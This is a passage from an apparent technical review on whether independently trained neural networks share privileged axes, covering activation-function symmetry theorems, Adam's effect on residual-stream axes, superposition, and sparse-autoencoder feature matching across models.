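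As mentioned earlier, Godfrey and colleagues showed that a ReLU allows only reordering and positive rescaling. The sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, allows only reordering. For the ReLU, they also prove that if all the allowed matrices map some finite set of directions onto itself, those directions must be unit axes or their negatives, so a ReLU singles out only the native axes.

Godfrey and colleagues tested this on a small image network by transforming one trained layer, freezing everything up to that point and retraining the rest. A random permutation with rescaling lowered accuracy much less than a random rotation did, which is consistent with the later frozen-rotation experiment by Brown and colleagues.

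### Special axes need not be shared axes

None of this forces two networks to have the same axes. For example, because any number t equals ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t), a layer of four ReLU units can pass on two numbers, x and y, by computing ReLU(x), ReLU(−x), ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y). It can also pass them on by computing ReLU(x + y), ReLU(−x − y), ReLU(x − y) and ReLU(y − x). The ReLU acts on particular axes in both versions, and the next layer can produce the same output from either, but no unit in one version has an exact counterpart in the other.

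Stitching experiments give a rough idea of how much the units differ between networks in practice. Godfrey and colleagues fed the output of one image network's early layers into the later layers of another, through a connecting layer that could only reorder the units and rescale them by positive factors. They tested 32 pairs of networks with an average accuracy of 91.3%. At most layers, stitching reduced accuracy by less than about 10%. The loss was smaller when the connecting layer could mix the units freely, which counts against the strong form of the convergent basis hypothesis.

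The fairly small loss under the strict connecting layer suggests that many units have usable counterparts. But this is weaker evidence than a rotation test would give. Godfrey and colleagues did not stitch from a randomly rotated layer, so we don't know how well reordering and rescaling would have worked for arbitrary axes.

### When shared geometry forces shared units

The four-unit layer can use different axes because its task, copying two numbers, is linear and doesn't need a ReLU. Suppose the task is instead to compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(y). The graph of this function over the plane of x and y has creases along the lines x = 0 and y = 0. Units that respond to x + y and x − y make creases along the diagonals, and no weighted sum of their outputs has creases along x = 0 and y = 0. Harder tasks plausibly need more creases in particular places, which leaves less choice of axes.

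This idea underlies the theorem of Yamins and Nayebi about two networks, A and B, whose weighted sums are linearly related at two adjacent layers. The linear function from A to B may rotate, stretch and shift the space but must not lose information. For ReLU networks, the proof goes roughly as follows:

1. The next layer's sums in A are W·ReLU(z) + b, where z holds the current layer's sums. The slope of this function changes only where some unit's sum is zero, so each unit makes one crease. The size of the change depends on the weights that read the unit.
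2. The same is true of B. Because B's current sums are a linear function of A's, we can draw B's creases in A's space.
3. The next layer's sums in B are also a linear function of those in A. Such a function can tilt a surface or change how sharp a crease is, but it can't remove a crease, add one or move one. The two networks must therefore have their creases in the same places.
4. Every crease in A now coincides with one in B. If two linear functions (with constant shifts) are zero in exactly the same places, one is a multiple of the other. Each of A's units therefore has a counterpart in B that differs only by a constant factor.

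The proof requires every unit to make a visible crease of its own. The inputs must fall on both sides of the crease and fill the space around it, the next layer must use the unit's output, and no other unit may have its crease in the same place. Yamins and Nayebi call such units "used". The copying layer doesn't meet these conditions because ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) have their creases in the same place and the changes in slope cancel.

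If all the units in a ReLU network are used, the arbitrary basis hypothesis can't be exactly true of the weighted sums at both of two adjacent layers, because the second layer's creases would be in different places in different networks. The hypothesis can still be approximately true if the networks share their geometry only roughly, or if many units do nothing the task needs.

The constant factor in step 4 may be negative. A unit in A can then be active after the ReLU exactly when its counterpart in B is silent, so the two would not match well under a score that keeps signs. Yamins and Nayebi also prove a version for softplus, a smoothed ReLU that curves everywhere instead of having a crease. The match in that version is exact, with no change of sign or scale, but the conditions are somewhat stricter.

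### Working back from the output

Yamins and Nayebi's second main result assumes that the networks agree only at the last layer, whereas the first theorem assumes that they agree, up to linear maps, at adjacent layers. Each value at the last layer is a weighted sum of activation functions applied to the layer below. If only one set of functions can produce that sum, the units in the layer below must match. Matched units are also linearly related, so the same argument applies to the next layer down, and so on towards the input. Yamins and Nayebi call this "zippering".

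The difficult part is showing that only one set of functions works. The copying layer is a counterexample, because inserting such layers at different depths in two networks leaves their outputs unchanged. Yamins and Nayebi exclude these cases by requiring each layer to be minimal, which roughly means that no unit's contribution duplicates or cancels another's. They then show that the remaining exceptions require combinations of weights that have zero probability of occurring when weights are drawn at random.

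Real networks never agree exactly at the output, and the mismatch can grow at each step back. For a layer r of width d, below a final layer s, the share of matched units is at least

1 − e² · (L_r · … · L_{s−1})² / ((1 − θ)² · d)

Here e is the mismatch at the final layer, θ is how closely two units must agree to count as matched, and each L is the largest factor by which the mismatch can grow from one layer to the one below. Suppose e is 0.01, θ is 0.9, d is 64 and every L is 2. Then at least 84% of the units must match five layers back from the output. Seven layers back, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated these factors for real networks, so we don't know whether the guarantee would hold in the middle layers of a deep network.

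### Do real networks meet the conditions?

The theorems are most informative if the task needs a large share of a layer's units. Yamins and Nayebi think this share is often moderate or high. They point out that image classifiers have fairly narrow layers given how much ImageNet covers, and that larger language models keep getting better at prediction, so they apparently use the added capacity. They acknowledge that this evidence is indirect and suggest measuring the share by pruning units or retraining with narrower layers. Very wide networks are probably an exception. In the ones Ito and colleagues studied, strong weight decay left only a few units strongly active.

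Training could also lead networks to the exceptional weights. The argument that these weights have zero probability assumes that weights are drawn at random, but training selects them. Yamins and Nayebi see no particular reason to expect this to be a problem but leave the question open. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* describes a simple case in which training violates minimality, because every unit turns towards one of the same two directions and the layer fills with duplicates. The networks in that case still share their axes, so the conditions, though sufficient for convergence, are not necessary.

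Yamins and Nayebi support their account with measurements by Thobani and colleagues (2025), who compared AlexNet-like networks trained from different random weights. A linear map from one such network to another fits quite well before each activation function, clearly less well after it, and well again at the next layer's weighted sums. Yamins and Nayebi take the drop in fit as a sign that the task uses the units' nonlinearity.

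The same pattern is evidence that the units don't all match. If every unit in one network were a positive multiple of a unit in the other, a ReLU would preserve that relationship, and the fit should be about as good after the ReLU as before it. Negative multiples might explain part of the difference, but otherwise many units must lack a close counterpart.

The theory also predicts that harder tasks produce more agreement, which is easier to test. Yamins and Nayebi cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025) on recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. On harder tasks, networks trained from different starts developed more similar dynamics, even though their weights differed more. The rotation results of Kapoor and colleagues, which unlike Huang's concern axes, also fit the prediction. In all four of their convolutional designs, the largest drop in the matching score was bigger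 for networks trained on ImageNet (45% to 67%) than for those trained on CIFAR-100 (26% to 39%). ImageNet has more classes, but it also has larger pictures and many more of them, so difficulty may not be the cause.

### Adam and the residual stream

Activation functions can't directly explain why a transformer's residual stream has special axes, because none acts on the stream itself. The main suspected cause is Adam, the usual optimiser for language models.

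Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, which lists how strongly the loss depends on each weight. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient (m) and one of its squared gradient (v), and changes the weight by

−η · m / √v

where η is the step size. Weights with small gradients therefore move about as fast as weights with large ones, as long as their gradients are equally consistent. Because Adam performs this division separately for each weight, its steps depend on the axes in which the computer stores the weights.

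Suppose two weights have a gradient of (3, 1). On the first step, m/√v is the sign of each gradient component, so both weights move by the same amount. Now suppose we store the same weights in axes rotated by 45 degrees, where the gradient is (2.83, −1.41), take the optimiser's step there and convert the result back to the original axes. The table leaves out the update's minus sign and step size.

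| Optimiser | Step in the original axes | Step in the turned axes, converted back |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Adam, first step | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

Gradient descent takes the same step whether the weights are written in the original coordinates or in rotated ones, but Adam steps in a different direction. Over many steps, Adam can reach different networks in the two coordinate systems.

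Elhage, Lasenby and Olah attributed the extreme axes in the residual stream to Adam after ruling out other causes. The extreme values remained in their model with the simpler normalisation, which treats all directions alike. Rounding errors were another possible cause, because computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes. To test this, they trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. Each layer received the stream in rotated axes, and its output was rotated back before returning to the stream.

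In this model, the extreme values appeared along the rotated axes that the layers used, while the stream's own axes looked like random directions. In another model, every connection to the stream had a different rotation, and the extreme values almost disappeared. Both models reached about the same loss as an ordinary one. The special axes therefore seem to depend on many layers using the same axes for their weights, and a model does not need them to reach that loss. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah still attributed the special axes to Adam only provisionally, because they had not trained a model without it.

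In the comparison mentioned earlier, Caples and Neuhaus trained a model of 12 million parameters on simple children's stories with two different optimizers. With Adam, the kurtosis of the stream rose to more than 100 above the Gaussian value. With gradient descent and momentum, which treats all directions alike, it stayed near the Gaussian value throughout training, although training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The difference is large enough to leave little doubt about the optimizer's effect in this model, but the model is very small.

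It is less clear how Adam produces the special axes. Caples and Neuhaus leave the mechanism open, and Shi and colleagues list the effect of adaptive optimisers as an unsolved problem even for the linear autoencoder. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) identifies the closeness of Adam's updates to orthogonal matrices as a promising indicator of its sensitivity to the choice of axes. This could help build a theory, but it does not yet explain how the special axes arise.

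All of this evidence concerns axes that are special within a model. Adam could also make axes convergent if it tends to put each strong feature on one axis instead of spreading it over many. Two models that learn the same strong features would then have matching axes, apart from order and sign. De Varda and colleagues found a small native-random gap in language models, and the gap grew during training. We would expect this if Adam puts some features on single axes. Researchers could test the idea by training several models with each optimiser to the same loss and running the rotation test on both groups. If Adam is responsible, only the models trained with Adam should show a gap.

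### Specialised units without an activation function

Image networks provide further evidence that activation functions don't fully explain why networks share axes. In *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, Robinson and Bonner (2025) predicted one person's brain scans from the units of several networks. They then kept only the units with the largest weights, refitted the prediction and measured how much accuracy remained. If a few specialised units carry most of the relevant information, a small fraction of the native units should predict the scans better than the same fraction of randomly rotated axes.

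Several vision transformers passed this test, although the layers tested have no activation function at their output. In some of them, a few native units did as well as the same number of principal components. With the same transformer design, units were more specialised after training without labels, or on images paired with text, than after training to classify ImageNet images.

Kapoor and colleagues found no shared axes in vision transformers, the one clear null result in image networks. Those transformers had been trained to classify labelled pictures, and in Robinson and Bonner's study that kind of training produced the less specialised units. Transformers trained in other ways might show a native-random gap. Robinson and Bonner suggest that the optimiser is the likely source of the specialised units, but they did not vary it, and they report results for only one person's brain.

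### Interventions on the axes

The most direct way to test whether activation functions make axes special is to change the directions in which they act. Bird (2025) did this in *The Spotlight Resonance Method* by applying tanh, another S-shaped function, along directions other than the unit axes. The main example is a small autoencoder for handwritten digits, with 24 hidden units and 48 special directions.

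To see where the activations gathered, Bird took two special directions at a time and rotated a cone through the plane containing them. At each angle, Bird measured the share of inputs whose activations lay within about 26 degrees of the cone's centre line. After training, this share rose as the cone approached a special direction and fell as it moved away. Before training, the share was close to zero at every angle. The activations did not gather around the ordinary unit axes.

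To exclude other causes of the clustering, Bird avoided Adam, weight decay and normalisation, and used networks with no activation function just before the measured layer. Without one there, the clustering must come from the learned weights and not from tanh squashing the values. An activation function can therefore make axes special by itself, and those axes need not be the units. The clustering was uneven. In some planes the cone contained around 90% of the inputs at its peak, and in many others close to none, so only some of the special directions seem to attract activations.

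The experiments used small networks and looked at each one separately. Bird's result implies that if two networks had the same unusual activation function but different starting weights, the activations in both would gather around directions from the same set. The convergent basis hypothesis requires the same inputs to gather around the same directions in both networks, after reordering if necessary, and Bird's result doesn't imply that.

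In the experiment from *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, described earlier, networks trained to match a reference network's units were more accurate than networks trained not to match them. The difference was highly significant, with ten networks of each kind per layer. Srivastava and colleagues think this supports the idea that activation functions make some axes better for the task than others. If so, training would push separate networks towards the same good axes, which would supply the missing step.

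The experiment doesn't test that idea directly, since every network kept its usual activation functions. A useful comparison would remove the activation function at the chosen layer, which should shrink or eliminate the advantage if the idea is right. The abstract also reports no networks trained without either objective, so matching the reference may not have helped at all. Forcing networks to avoid the reference's units could have lowered accuracy by itself, for instance by keeping them from using features that any good solution needs.

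## Can networks share features without sharing units?

Two networks might learn the same features (properties of the input, such as "circle" or "red") but combine them differently in their units. Their geometry would then differ, and no rotation would make the units match. Both hypotheses exclude this case because they assume that two networks have roughly the same geometry and differ at most in their axes.

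Networks can share features without sharing units when they use superposition, which is Elhage and colleagues' term for representing more features than there are units. Each feature gets its own direction, but a layer of N units has room for only N perpendicular directions, so some have to overlap. The overlap does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning rarely present, because overlapping features then seldom occur together.

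### Three features in two units

Suppose two networks each represent circles, stripes and the colour red with two units, whose responses can be negative. Each feature appears in one picture in a hundred, independently of the others, so only about 3 pictures in 10,000 contain more than one feature.

| Picture contains | Network A: unit 1 | Network A: unit 2 | Network B: unit 1 | Network B: unit 2 |
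|---|---|---|---|---|
| A circle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stripes | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Red | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both networks can tell the three features apart. Circles and stripes share a unit in network A, and red and stripes share one in network B, in each case with opposite signs. This sharing sometimes causes mistakes. For example, a striped circle gives zero on both of A's units, just as a blank picture does.

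The features are independent and equally variable, so we can compute the correlation between two units from their weights. We multiply the weights feature by feature, add up the products and divide by the product of the two weight vectors' lengths. Unit 1 has weights (1, −1, 0) in one network and (1, 0, 0) in the other, so the correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

| | B: unit 1 | B: unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
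| A: unit 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| A: unit 2 | 0 | 0.71 |

The best matching has an average correlation of 0.71, although the networks represent exactly the same features. The best rotation of B's axes raises the average only to 0.75, even if we scale the units to equal variance.

Suppose a network C treats circles and stripes as A does, but adds a fourth feature, dots, which shares unit 2 with red and has the opposite sign. C has a feature that A lacks, yet their units match with an average correlation of 0.85. Unit matching therefore ranks A as more similar to C than to B.

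We can recover the agreement between A and B by splitting each unit into its positive and negative parts. The positive part of A's unit 1 detects circles, its negative part detects stripes, and the positive part of unit 2 detects red. The same procedure gives three detectors in B, and each correlates at about 0.99 with its counterpart in A.

### Does separating the features raise the match?

Nobody knows a real network's features in advance, so researchers try to find them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network that turns a layer's activations into a much longer list of feature activations, only a few of which are nonzero. It then rebuilds the original activations by adding up one learned direction for each active feature, and it is trained to make the rebuilt activations as accurate as possible.

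Longon and colleagues tested whether this raises the match between networks. They first calculated how much superposition should lower the match. If a unit in one network responds to a single feature and its partner in the other mixes n features equally, the correlation between the two units is 1/√n, which is 0.58 for three features.

They then trained pairs of toy networks to represent 64 sparse features with 8, 16 or 32 units. They compared units by their weights on the features that both networks had learned, and almost every unit had a correlation below 0.5 with its best match in the other network. Replacing the units with SAE features raised the soft matching score considerably for the networks with 16 and 32 units, but lowered it for those with 8, perhaps because those two networks had few features in common.

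The results for real image networks were mixed. Longon and colleagues compared two ResNet50 networks and two ViT-B/16 vision transformers, with the networks in each pair trained from different random weights. SAE features matched between networks better than units did at both transformer layers they tested and at a deep ResNet50 layer, but worse at a middle ResNet50 layer. Longon and colleagues suggest that the features in the middle layer were already fairly well separated, so the SAE mainly added errors.

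Kapoor and colleagues found no shared axes in vision transformers. Together with the transformer result from Longon and colleagues, this suggests that vision transformers might share features without sharing units. The two studies recorded slightly different activations, though, since Longon and colleagues used the output of a feed-forward step and not the residual stream.

Longon and colleagues also used linear regression, which can combine one network's features to predict the other network's units. SAE features from one network generally predicted the other network's units better than its own units did. The SAE features also improved the prediction of one person's brain scans by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the transformer, with similar patterns in three other people. But predicting one network's SAE features from the other's usually worked worse than predicting units from units. If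 the SAEs had recovered the shared features cleanly, predicting features from features should have given the best scores. Longon and colleagues attribute the lower scores to accumulated errors from using two imperfect SAEs.

Superposition also affects measures that ignore rotation. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) derive the effect for RSA, linear CKA and linear regression in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*. If two networks pack the same n features into m units in unrelated random ways, their CKA is about m/(m + n). With ten times as many features as units, CKA is only 0.09, even though the features are identical. CKA can also rank pairs of networks in the wrong order. It is 0.60 for networks A and B above, but 0.79 for A and C. Liu and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in simulations. They describe unrelated random packing as the worst case, and real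 networks may well pack their features in similar ways.

They also tested pairs of trained vision models, including DINO and CLIP. In most cases, one model's SAE features predicted the other model's activations better than its raw activations did. However, they trained the SAEs for each pair jointly and rewarded each model's features for reconstructing the other model's activations, which weakens this evidence.

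### Matching features between language models

SAE features don't depend on a layer's axes. If we rotate a layer and rotate the SAE's weights to match, every feature activation stays the same. Two networks could therefore have perfectly matching SAE features under either hypothesis, and a good match between features is not evidence that the networks share units.

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine copies of the language model Pythia-70M trained from different random seeds. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on one copy's residual stream failed on the others. From the third layer onwards, its reconstructions were on average worse than guessing the mean activation. After a single fitted rotation of another copy's stream, the same SAE explained between 85% and 99% of the variance.

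Those percentages overstate the agreement. In a smaller network McCann also tested, an SAE explained 94% to 98% of the variance even in random noise with the same covariance as the real activations. A better test is whether a feature is active on the same text in both copies. The average correlation between a feature's activations in the two copies was 0.01 to 0.08 before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. The copies evidently share features that the SAE misses without a rotation, but a rotation doesn't align all the features.

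McCann concludes that the copies differ by a uniformly random rotation. De Varda and colleagues found a small advantage for the native axes in the same family of models, which contradicts a literal reading of McCann's conclusion. But an advantage that small would hardly show up in McCann's statistics, which compare the whole rotation matrix with random ones.

A newer approach is to train one SAE for several models at once. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) did this for four language models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. Each model has its own weights for converting activations into the shared features and back. The shared SAE explained 96.6% as much variance as SAEs trained separately for each model. Its feature activations correlated 1.8 times as strongly between models as those of separate SAEs matched after training.

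Training itself produces some of this agreement, because it rewarded features that could reconstruct several models' activations. A more informative test is to reconstruct one model's activations from another model's features. This worked better than the best linear map between the two residual streams for all twelve ordered pairs of models. A linear map can absorb any rotation, so the result suggests that the models share features that a comparison of their geometry would miss. But the test somewhat favored the features, because information from the target model helped determine which features were active, and the linear map didn't use that information.

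*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a related method that converts each model's activations into a common space and then trains a single SAE there. On the same input, any two models shared about 24 of their 32 most active features. The overlap was just as large for a model left out of the SAE's training.

### Features that vary between training runs

The main objection is that an SAE's features depend on its random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same language model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as shared if the weights that detect it and the direction it adds to the reconstruction both closely matched those of the same feature in the other SAE. By this standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each shared 42%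 of them on Pythia-160M, and SAEs with 131,000 features each shared 30% on Llama 3 8B.

With nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of features still appeared in only one. Many of these had a clear interpretation, so they weren't simply noise. Overlap was higher among smaller SAEs. It was also higher among SAEs trained with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty than among the newer TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active.

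This makes it hard to interpret a poor match between two models. A feature may lack a counterpart because the second model doesn't represent it, or because the second SAE happened to divide up the activations differently. A good match can also be misleading. Paulo and Belrose point out that one public collection of SAEs used the same seed throughout, which probably inflated a reported match between features in adjacent layers.

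In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs with about 16,000 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's, but the two are not directly comparable because these SAEs were smaller and the matching criterion was looser, comparing only the directions that rebuild the activations.

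Removing the stable features also damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Stable features more often responded to phrases and grammatical roles, and unstable ones to surface details such as fragments of words. If the same is true in other models, researchers could concentrate on the stable features when comparing models and lose little.

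Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features from different runs span similar subspaces, so the SAEs may be choosing different axes within the same region. Li and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about small groups of units in image networks. The SAE evidence is weaker because these subspaces have an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole stream's, and two subspaces that large would overlap heavily by chance.

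### Dimensions shared by many image networks

Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, looked for common content in principal components instead of units or SAEs. They measured how well linear regression could predict each component of a network from other networks, and called the average correlation for a component its universality.

The study covered more than 200,000 components from three sets of trained networks. One set contained 20 copies of ResNet-18 trained from different random weights, another 19 networks of different designs, and the third 9 copies of ResNet-50 trained on different tasks. In every set, most components had a universality near 0, and a small minority had a universality near 1. These universal components appeared at all depths, including the deepest layers, and were the easiest to predict from human brain scans. Keeping only the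 universal components, fewer than ten per network, had little effect on a network's representational similarity to the brain.

Untrained networks had universal components too, because photographs have regular statistics that even random filters pick up. But those components were much less similar to the brain, so image statistics alone don't explain the results for trained networks.

Because principal components depend only on geometry, rotating a network's axes would leave all these findings unchanged. They show that networks with different designs and tasks share some directions, but not whether any unit lies along one of them. The finding that most components are unique to one network should also be read with caution, because counting components gives one that explains a tiny part of the activity the same weight as one that explains most of it. Superposition can also make shared features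 look unique. In the worked example, A's principal components are its two units, and a regression from B predicts them with correlations of only 0.87 and 0.71.

### Should researchers study units or directions?

Two networks can share an axis that represents more than one feature. If network B had packed its features exactly as network A did, every unit would have a perfect counterpart, but unit 1 would still respond to both circles and stripes. Longon and colleagues suggest that real networks may converge on similar packings. If they do, a catalogue of recurring units could be useful for many networks, but some of its entries would have to list several unrelated features.

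Mixed responses don't show that axes are arbitrary, either. De Varda and colleagues point out that a unit may respond to several things and still follow one of them more closely than a random mixture of all the units would.

The case for studying directions rests largely on superposition. If a layer has more features than units, at least some features can't have a unit of their own. In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that networks trained to classify recover the underlying features only up to a linear mixture, which a sparse method can then separate. On this view, the units are just the mixture that training happened to produce. Directions are also useful in practice. Researchers can use them to read whether a language model represents a statement as true, and can change a model's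 behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. The large gap between native and optimal axes in language models also supports studying directions.

One argument for units is that finding them doesn't require a second training run. Two researchers who study the same model will find the same units, but if each trains an SAE, they may get different features. Gerasimov and colleagues note that SAEs produce plausible-looking features even for untrained language models, so a plausible interpretation doesn't settle which features are real. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating SAE features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

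Recent work has also made units look more useful than one would expect from superposition. According to de Varda and colleagues, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found that circuits (the parts of a model that together carry out a task) are as sparse when traced through feed-forward units as through SAE features. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features closely follow a single unit, which supports the same view.

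The evidence for units comes mostly from feed-forward layers, and much of the evidence for directions comes from the residual stream, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. In a feed-forward layer, it makes sense to look at single units first and use an SAE for whatever they leave unexplained. In the residual stream, directions are the better starting point, although units still have some value there because the native axes have a small advantage.
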